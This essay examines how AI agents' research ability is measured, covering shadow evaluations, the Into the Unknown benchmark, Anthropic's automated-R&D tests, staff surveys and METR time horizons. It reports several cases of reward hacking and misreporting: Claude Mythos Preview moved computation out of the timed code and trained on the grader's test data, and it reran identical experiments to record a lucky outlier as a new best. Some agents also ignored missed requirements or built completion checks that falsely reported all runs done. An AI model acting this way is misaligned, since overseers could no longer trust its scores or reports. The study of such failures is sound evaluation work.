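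The other question, from a group that includes Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerns TabPFN and similar networks, which read labelled rows of a table as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed if the new rows come from a different population, a problem called distribution shift. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a shift harms accuracy but not when the shift is harmless. It also had to explain why its method suits these networks in particular.

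The authors wrote the questions, helped set the budgets and graded the results. They were supposed to avoid hinting at a promising path, but the notes for the second question list four special features of these networks and include a warning that a detector that ignores them is "leaving signal on the table". The authors already had finished papers when they wrote the questions, so they knew which questions had been worth asking, and the agents did not have to work that out.

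Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for GPUs, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, copies of the model with their own jobs, and could check its remaining money and time at any point. One subagent saw only the draft paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

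Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times:

- They worked around a fault in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's models. The fix restarted the session and lost some of the agent's accumulated context, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run.
- They extended the original 120-hour deadline by 24 hours. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "weak reject", with a list of what they would do if they had more time.
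- They asked both agents to rewrite their papers, because the prose was too hard to follow.

None of these interventions supplied a research idea, and the last two could only have helped the agents.

### Good engineering and two rejections

Africa gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1, a strong rejection. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

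The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help and got four rented GPU machines working after a missing system directory made them crash repeatedly. They also caught five false reports from their own subagents. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve, but none did.

Both authors said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The personas agent also found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, did not make it behave badly more generally. Africa considered this result significant, though mainly because it was unexpected.

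Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five reasons why promising starts led to poor papers:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They presented negative findings from small experiments as substantial contributions.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers attacked the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
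3. They did not backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained.
4. They managed their resources badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts their final model spending at $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.
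5. They drifted from their instructions. The team had asked for up to 48 hours of exploration before any writing. The personas agent planned about 42 hours and settled on a method after five.

The team repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It did find and use a dataset with a real distribution shift, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contained no new method. Kirgis and colleagues describe these faults but report no score from the original authors, so the repeat is weaker evidence than the two main runs.

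### Decisions that a packaged task would have made

Nobody gave the agents a dataset, and much of the data they chose was artificial. The personas agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained on small collections of text it wrote itself or generated with a model. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. Africa pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed. He also suspected that the poor data largely explained why the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviours it set out to study.

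The TabPFN agent used real tables but created most of the shifts itself. The alarm it recommended had an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the probability that the alarm ranks a randomly chosen harmful shift above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The alarm's advantage over guessing was therefore about 60% smaller on real shifts.

The agents reasonably started with synthetic data, but they also drew their main conclusions from it. Nguyen asked for more real datasets in the TabPFN paper, but wrote that adding them would not raise his score unless the paper also had a new detection method.

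The table lists decisions that the agents handled badly and that many benchmark tasks make in advance.

| Decision | What the agents did | What a packaged task supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | Relied on hand-picked traits and artificial shifts | A ready-made dataset |
| How to measure success | Counted typical words (personas) | A fixed metric |
| What to compare with | Rewrote an existing detector whose code was public (TabPFN) | A working baseline |
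| Whether to keep trying | Dropped their best ideas after small tests | A solution known to exist |

Dropping an idea after one small test is usually a mistake. Suppose a working idea fails the test 70% of the time and a useless idea always fails. By the formula for failed attempts, a researcher who was 50% confident in the idea should still be 41% confident after it fails. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first and rejected each one too readily, which left them with the least interesting ones.

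The TabPFN agent then argued that no detector using the network's internal workings could beat an ordinary one. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", although he agreed from experience that the signals it had tried don't work. An agent that knew a good detector existed would have had no reason to make that argument.

The agents also drew on less literature than the authors did. The TabPFN agent cited 36 works and the authors cited 69, while the personas agent cited 16 and the authors cited 52. Citation counts are a crude measure, and both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But Nguyen found that the recommended alarm was either the same as one published method or a fraction of another, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions he followed. Finding an overlapping method is not enough if the agent then presents the same method as a contribution.

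An evaluator could easily turn the TabPFN question into a self-contained task by supplying 50 real shifts, the code for existing detectors, and AUROC as the score. The same alarm would score 0.60, which is mediocre but looks respectable. The evaluator could not tell from the score that the method was old, and the agent would not have to decide whether its artificial shifts resembled real ones.

### Objections and replies

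Two questions are a small sample. An agent that succeeded on 60% of such questions would fail both 16% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning. This makes the failures seem less accidental, but all five runs used the same two questions, which the team had not chosen at random. The low scores are more informative than the two rejections alone, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

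A more serious objection is that the graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, is an author of the original TabPFN paper. Africa's draft review shows a trace of this involvement. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper".

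Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were poor by any standard, and they invite other experts to judge them. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no rival answer to defend, raised many of the same criticisms. For instance, it called the five hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case". This gives some support to the team's criticisms but less to their exact scores, because the reviewer never accepted any draft and may have been unable to recognise a good one. Outside experts can't yet check everything, because the team withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs as the original study was still unpublished in August 2026.

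The evaluation also lacks a human comparison. Nobody asked a researcher new to either question to spend six days on it, or graded the authors' own papers in the same way. Good human work often fails review too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2021, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An evaluator could send the agent's paper and the authors' paper, unlabelled, to experts who were involved in neither, though the agents' dense prose might reveal which paper was which.

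Six days may seem unfair to the agents, since the original authors had months and far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had only one question from a longer paper, that the original authors had judged the computing budget sufficient, and that the agents left much of their money unspent. The reviewers also objected mainly to the choice of experiments rather than their number. This is a good answer for the two Claude runs but a less convincing one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money, though partly through its own poor planning.

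The agents also had to produce a paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede that being unable to abstain may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result, but they think a human researcher would have changed course in time. The option to abstain can change behaviour a great deal, as it did for some agents in ImpossibleBench. A future shadow evaluation could let an agent submit a short account of what it had ruled out and why it stopped, and the authors could grade that judgment.

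The scaffold may have caused some of the failures. Eight of the 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand thought that a stronger scaffold might fix a failed run, and three more thought it would. Outside experts similarly said in *Nature*'s news report, which appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), that tighter guardrails around the model could solve part of the problem. The Codex run addresses this only partly, because it changed both the model and the scaffold and covered one question. A simple program could certainly have enforced the page limit, but it is harder to see how one could have warned the agent that its evidence was too weak, especially as the AI reviewers had already done so.

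The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent. To limit the effect of this view, the team collected predictions before the runs, and the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". The team also reported disagreements about why the agents failed. Some coauthors blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had locked into their first conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who disagree with them to join the core team of future evaluations. The team's views could most easily have influenced which questions it chose and how it read the logs, and a team with more varied views would help with both.

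### Fifteen questions from national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, used more questions. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and machine learning for science. Each follow-up came with conditions, set in advance, that a successful paper would have to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions. They had open web access and no time limit.

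Nine agents made one attempt at each question, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all the checks for honest reporting on 11 questions. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one of those checks, most often because the paper did not match its code.

The zero pass rate overstates how far the agents fell short, because a single missed condition failed a paper. In 128 of the papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the tests, were inadequate. A stricter scaffold might fix much of that. But 83 papers also missed scientific targets that the scientists had set. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra met the standard on four of the 15 questions. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents is less certain than the finding that no agent passed.

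The results come from different researchers, other fields and mostly newer models, and they broadly support the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues examined 64 runs by hand. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work, and in 34 it noticed that it had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from the same incomplete schedule, so the check reported that all 41 scheduled runs were done.

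The two studies seem to disagree about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 to misrepresent its results, while in *Into the Unknown* the same model failed at least one honesty check on each of the 15 questions. This is partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a paper more persuasive, whereas Lee and colleagues also counted mismatches that could be careless errors. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to double-check its subagents' work.

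Conditions written in advance make it harder for a grader to reject a paper for taking an unwelcome approach. But the agent also learns from them what a convincing answer would look like, which is part of what a researcher has to work out. Because nobody has pursued these follow-ups, some targets may be unreachable, whereas in a shadow evaluation the authors know how far their own attempt got.

### Cheaper graders

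Authors' time limits how far shadow evaluations can grow, but many authors will help if the job is small. Bao and Evans (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to rate research ideas that language models had generated from their own papers. About 5.5% took part, and these 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. But rating an idea takes far less work than checking a finished paper and its experiments, and the scientists who accepted may differ from those who didn't.

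AI judges cost much less, but their verdicts can differ greatly from those of Africa and Nguyen. In an experiment on the preprint platform alphaXiv, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with similar human preprints without being told which were which. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports these average scores out of 10.

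| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims supported by evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the authors gave the agents' papers only 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, largely because of weak experiments. The alphaXiv agents could choose easier problems. People set their general topics, but the agents formed their own hypotheses and often picked small variations on existing tests. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so other agents could check results by running the code. The AI judges may also have rewarded thorough documentation that a specialist would disregard. Having the same AI judges score both the shadow papers and the authors' originals would help separate these explanations.

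### Cost, expiry and checking

Private research questions also come from a laboratory's internal work, as in METR's test with issues from its own code repository. Papers newer than a model's training data are an easier substitute to obtain, although they are private only in that the model wasn't trained on them.

| Source of the question | Cost | When it expires | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
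| Unpublished paper (shadow evaluation) | Up to $3,000 in model fees per run, GPU time and days of expert review | When the paper or its main findings become public | The authors at first, and other experts after publication |
| Follow-up that nobody has pursued (*Into the Unknown*) | Scientists' time to write and correct the conditions, and about 14 hours per run | When someone publishes an answer or a useful attempt | Anyone can apply the conditions, but specialists must judge whether they are the right ones |
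| A laboratory's internal work | Staff time to restore old files and grade the results | When the work is published or enters a model's training data | Staff, and outsiders only if the laboratory gives them access |
| Recent paper with its method removed (ResearchGym) | $10–20 in model fees and 12–24 hours per run | Separately for each model, once its training data include the paper | Anyone who can run the grader |

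The figures for ResearchGym come from Garikaparthi and colleagues. Its tasks are by far the cheapest to repeat, but the more expensive tasks keep more of the open-ended work.

Publishing material about a research question shortens the time it can be used as a test. The original personas paper is now public, so a new agent with web access could look up its answer. The TabPFN paper was still private in August, but the published review already shows which internal signals don't work and which earlier methods the agent's alarm resembles. Lee and colleagues released their agents' full records, so later models may learn from 135 failed attempts. If evaluators kept all this secret, nobody else could check their conclusions. As a compromise, they could publish everything about some questions and hold others back for the next round.

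Expiry also makes it hard to measure progress. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, but each round will need new questions. If next year's agent scores a 4 and this year's scored a 2, the agent may have improved or the question may have been easier. An evaluator can reduce this problem by also running older models, where they are still available, on each new question before the paper appears. The older models' scores then show how hard the question is.

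## Judging whether the scores are too high or too low

An evaluator who runs older models on each new question can learn which model does better and, after several rounds, how fast models are improving, but not how good any of them is at research. So whether the scores are too high or too low depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from them.

### Level, ranking and rate

An evaluator may want to measure an agent's level of ability (how much of a specified body of research it can do), rank several agents, or measure how fast agents improve. A distortion in the tasks can make one of these measurements inaccurate without affecting the others.

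Suppose a set of tasks makes every agent's time horizon twice as long as it would be on real projects. The tasks still rank the agents correctly. They also give the right growth rate, because a horizon that grows fourfold in a year on real projects also grows fourfold on the tasks. But if developers start training on similar tasks, and the exaggeration rises from twofold to fourfold over the year, the measured horizon grows eightfold. It then appears to double every four months when it really doubles every six.

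Kwa's January 2026 note for METR illustrates how imprecise absolute scores can be. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa stands by the long-run finding that horizons doubled every six to seven months. But the human times for most of METR's longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

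Rankings are especially sensitive to the scaffold. Changing the scaffold nearly halved GPT-5.4's score on the reproduction tasks of Nadgir and colleagues, so an evaluator who tested two equally good models in different scaffolds could score one far higher than the other.

### The likely direction of each error

| Distortion | Likely error in the level | What reverses it | Effect on ranking or rate |
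|---|---|---|---|
| No literature | Too low | The real work depends on finding papers, doubting them and checking that an idea is new | Holds back strong agents more, so it narrows their lead |
| Invented domain | Too low | The rules are short and the data clean, so a textbook method works | Puts agents that find a familiar workaround far ahead |
| Known solution | Too high | The solution took more time, data or computing than the agent gets | Helps strong agents more, because they can use the time they save |
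| Automatic scoring | Too high | The tests reject good work, or the instructions omit what the tests require | Makes the rate too fast if developers train on similar tasks |
| Sealed environment | Too high | The agent loses tools that it would normally use | Changes the ranking if some scaffolds make up for the missing tools |
| Short budget | Too low | The score is relative to people who start slowly but keep improving for longer | Favours fast agents over thorough ones |

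Most contamination-proof tasks have several of these distortions. For example, an invented task with a hidden solution and an automatic grader has one distortion that probably lowers the score and two that probably raise it. Nobody has measured all three on the same agents, so an evaluator can't assume they cancel out.

The distortions can raise or lower an agent's score relative to people, because they affect people too. An unfamiliar task lowers the raw scores of both groups. If people's scores fall more than agents' scores do, the agents look better by comparison.

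Anthropic describes a test of this kind in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Claude Opus 4.6. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and a few measurements of how well they work. The model had to predict how well other sequences would work and design better ones. Its average score over eight attempts placed it in the top quarter when compared with 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology.

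Neither the people nor the model knew much about where the sequences came from. This prevented contamination, but it also kept specialists from using what they knew about a particular molecule. A model that remembers a lot of biology loses something too when the source is hidden. The people had been taking the test since 2018, so some may have used older software, which would make the model look better by comparison. The result supports a claim about analysing an unfamiliar dataset in two or three hours. Anthropic calls the test necessary but insufficient as a sign of design ability.

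The human times METR used to calculate its horizons contain errors in both directions. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR timed, so horizons based on their times would be shorter. But METR left failed human attempts out of its time estimates, and including them would increase both the estimates and the agents' horizons.

### Passing the tasks without replacing a researcher

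Anthropic's experience in 2026 is among the best evidence that scores on self-contained tasks can be too high. In February, under its safety policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To show that a model could not, Anthropic gave the model research tasks that such a researcher should be able to do. For some tasks, Anthropic also estimated how long a human expert would need to reach a given result.

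| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Threshold (estimated human time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up GPU code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up language model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
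| Write a compiler (harder tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Scaled-down projects by Anthropic's researchers | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 (no estimate) |

Mythos Preview passed every threshold except the one for the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model's abilities fell short. The table is also a poor guide to ranking models, since Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the six tasks, even though Anthropic considers Opus 4.6 an upgrade in almost all cases.

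Some high scores in these tests came from cheating. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the section of code that the grader timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks flagged, and people reviewed all the top scores. Without these precautions, the scores would have overstated the model's ability even at these narrow tasks.

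Mythos Preview did much worse at some of Anthropic's everyday work. After one optimization job, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. In another case, it correctly answered a question about Anthropic's own software, then confidently switched to a wrong answer. A single test settled the question, but only after the user asked for it.

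These failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations, where the engineering was competent but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Anthropic picked the examples because they illustrated broader problems and were easy to share, so they don't show how often the model fails. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 failed a "significant number" of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

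### What the staff surveys can support

Most of Anthropic's automatic tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

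Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Anthropic reported that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reports a final result of 0 of 16.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that this total counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one unknown.

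For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought that it was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would lower these numbers but did not do one. The count for Opus 4.6 was 5 of 16 before its follow-up, so opinion had hardly changed between the models. The reported totals, 0 of 16 and 5 of 18, suggest a big jump because only the Opus 4.6 total was taken after a follow-up.

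Even if the 18 people were a random sample of technical staff, the share of all technical staff who thought Mythos Preview had at least a 50% chance of replacing a researcher could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. The sample may not have been random, and Anthropic acknowledges that choosing whom to ask is difficult. Heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

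The updated version of the review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found further problems with the Opus 4.6 survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked this box.
- The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question also appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
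- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the risk report.

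Anthropic described the Mythos Preview survey as consistent with the model not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi objected, correctly, that the answers were also consistent with the opposite, so the survey is weak evidence either way. Anthropic says it based its decision mainly on extensive daily use of the model, which is better evidence than a survey but much harder for outsiders to check.

### Three hours on one test and 15 minutes on another

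METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed at 80% of tasks that take people that long. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam compared this estimate with a chart of OpenAI's own research tasks. From the chart, he read an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of the year, about one-twelfth of METR's estimate.

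METR's tasks plausibly overstate what agents can do in real research, since agents do worse on messier work. But the two figures differ in several other ways, so the gap between them may not show how large the overstatement is.

- They describe different models. METR tested one Anthropic model, while OpenAI combined results from its own models over seven months. Naam also compares 15 minutes with horizons of 4 and 11 hours for two OpenAI models, but he extrapolated those from a general index of ability.
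- They define success differently. METR usually scores the final result with a program. OpenAI's figure counts tasks that the model completed without human intervention, so a task that needed one sentence of advice would not count.
- They draw on different selections of tasks. Kwa says METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. OpenAI's tasks came from its daily work, and staff may avoid giving a model jobs that they expect it to fail.
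- They may measure human time differently. METR times outsiders on tasks that need little background. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a 15-minute job could take a newcomer much longer.

The last difference could account for the whole gap. In METR's test with issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 15 minutes would take a newcomer 75 to 270 minutes, a range that includes METR's 186. The ratio comes from too few tasks to support a real conversion, but it shows that both horizons could be right, because METR's compares an agent with a newcomer and OpenAI's compares one with an insider.

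Both numbers are also rough. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, so the 80% point lies close to the edge of the shortest group, where the data have little detail.

METR's 80% horizon depends on the shape of a fitted curve. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

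1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

and the 80% horizon is *h* × 4<sup>−1/*b*</sup>. With *h* at 12 hours and *b* at 1, this gives 3 hours. Suppose a new model improves only on the longest tasks, which raises *h* to 13 hours but flattens the curve to a *b* of 0.9. Its 80% horizon falls to about 2 hours 47 minutes, although it does no worse on any task. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

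Naam acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like but still finds the difference remarkable. It gives an evaluator reason to doubt that a three-hour horizon carries over to work inside a company, but it does not justify a correction factor of 12. A fair comparison would run the same model on both sets of tasks, with the same human timing and the same rule about help. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

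### Scores that are too low

On Anthropic's task of speeding up GPU code, the standard scaffold produced scores well below what Opus 4.6 could achieve. With that scaffold, the model's best run made the code 190 times faster, just below the 200× that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, its best run reached 427×, well above the 300× that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore improved the result more than switching to the newer Mythos Preview, which reached 399× with the standard scaffold. Both figures for Opus 4.6 are best runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

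Some staff also had better results from Opus 4.6 in real use than the replacement survey suggests. They reported that, with some guidance, it sometimes finished in less than a day a task that would take an entry-level researcher a week. Most evaluations allow no guidance, so a task that needed one correction would count as a failure. METR's merge study, which allowed no revision, probably underestimated agents for this reason.

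Mistakes by evaluators can lower scores too. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the scores hardly changed. The same limit could matter much more in a long project with a large codebase.

Withheld tools and unfamiliar formats can make a bigger difference. GPT-5.4 failed most of the esoteric-language problems until it could use Python programs to generate the code. Removing the literature could lower scores as much for an agent that knows how to use it, though nobody has measured this on research tasks.

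### Faster research without replacement

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that AI can make a large difference to research without replacing researchers. METR spent 11 weeks examining data from inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although staff mainly used it as an assistant.

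Some well-informed people had expected much less. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

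In its May review, METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation if agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. The question about replacing a researcher had not covered this possibility. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic considered dramatic acceleration through relatively narrow abilities unlikely by default.

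However, METR's estimate is itself based on benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

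In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave far higher estimates, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity differs from a company's rate of progress. An evaluator who doubts a test score shouldn't correct it with an opinion survey that is just as doubtful.

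### How the mix of work changes the answer

An agent can be excellent at work with a clear metric and poor at everything else. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of metric-driven items and 5% of open-ended ones. If 60% of a group's items are metric-driven, its overall success rate is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.50.

If only 20% are metric-driven, the rate is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20.

In both cases, the agent would score 80% on a set of tasks with clear metrics. That score would overstate its ability by 30 points for the first group and 60 for the second.

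A single project may need both kinds of work in sequence, for example finding a promising question and then building a method that performs well on it. If success at one is independent of success at the other, the agent completes

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04,

or 4% of projects. The assumption of independence hardly matters here, because the agent can never complete more than the 5% of projects in which the open-ended part succeeds.

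| Agent's success rates | 60:40 mix | 20:80 mix | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% metric-driven, 5% open-ended | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 95% metric-driven, 5% open-ended | 59% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% metric-driven, 20% open-ended | 56% | 32% | 16% |

The mix also affects the rate of progress. Raising metric-driven success from 80% to 95% would be a big advance on a benchmark but would barely increase the number of completed projects. The same 15-point gain on open-ended work would quadruple that number.

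These figures describe an agent working alone. The agent's 80% becomes much more useful if a researcher does the open-ended part well, so an agent that completes few projects by itself can still greatly speed up a laboratory. If metric-driven work takes 60% of a project's hours and agents do all of it almost instantly, people can finish 2.5 times as many projects, because each one takes only 40% of the time it did before. If that work takes 20% of the hours, they can finish only 1.25 times as many.

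Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity, because additional research effort brings diminishing returns.

### Why a failure can be stronger evidence than a pass

Safety decisions often depend on showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A task that is easier and cleaner than real research suits this purpose, because an agent that could do the real work should almost always pass it. Failing is therefore strong evidence that the agent can't do the real work. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the agent may only be able to manage the easier version.

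Anthropic used this reasoning for its suite of scaled-down research projects. A model that couldn't do most of them would not meet the standard for an entry-level researcher, so a score below 0.6 would show that the model had not reached the threshold. A score above 0.6 would only mean that the model needed closer examination. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored above 0.6, so Anthropic had to rely on staff surveys and its own judgment.

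To see the size of the difference, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent can do the real research. The last two columns show how this belief should change after a single result.

| Kind of task | Chance that a capable agent passes | Chance that an incapable agent passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier and cleaner than real research | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
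| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |
| Artificially hard | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |

On the easier task, a failure lowers the belief by 25 points, while a pass raises it by only 10. Nearly every agent passes a saturated task, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass.

The rule doesn't hold when a task is artificially difficult. An agent may fail because the task bans a tool it would normally use, adds complicated invented rules to a simple problem, or allows too little time, or because the tests reject correct answers. A capable agent would often fail such a task too, so a failure lowers the evaluator's belief that the agent is capable only from 30% to 21%, and a pass becomes more informative than a failure.

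An evaluator can check for this problem by giving the task to people who do the real work well. If half of them fail under the same conditions, an agent's failure is weak evidence that it can't do the real work. This check can miss difficulties that affect only agents, so the evaluator should also read the transcripts of failed runs to see what went wrong.

A failure is also weak evidence that an agent can't do a task unless the evaluator has tried hard to get a good result. Anthropic ran each of its automatic research evaluations 30 times and reported the best score for most of them. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass at least once in 30 independent attempts about 96% of the time, so 30 failures are fairly convincing. But the GPU result shows that repeated attempts with one scaffold are not enough, because the standard scaffold never came near the experimental one's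 score.

The best of 30 runs suits a safety decision, where the main danger is missing an ability the model has. It would mislead a manager who wants to know whether an agent will do a job correctly the first time. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if success rates exceed 98%, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. An agent that passes a clean task 80% of the time might be too unreliable for such work but still capable enough that a safety assessment should include it.
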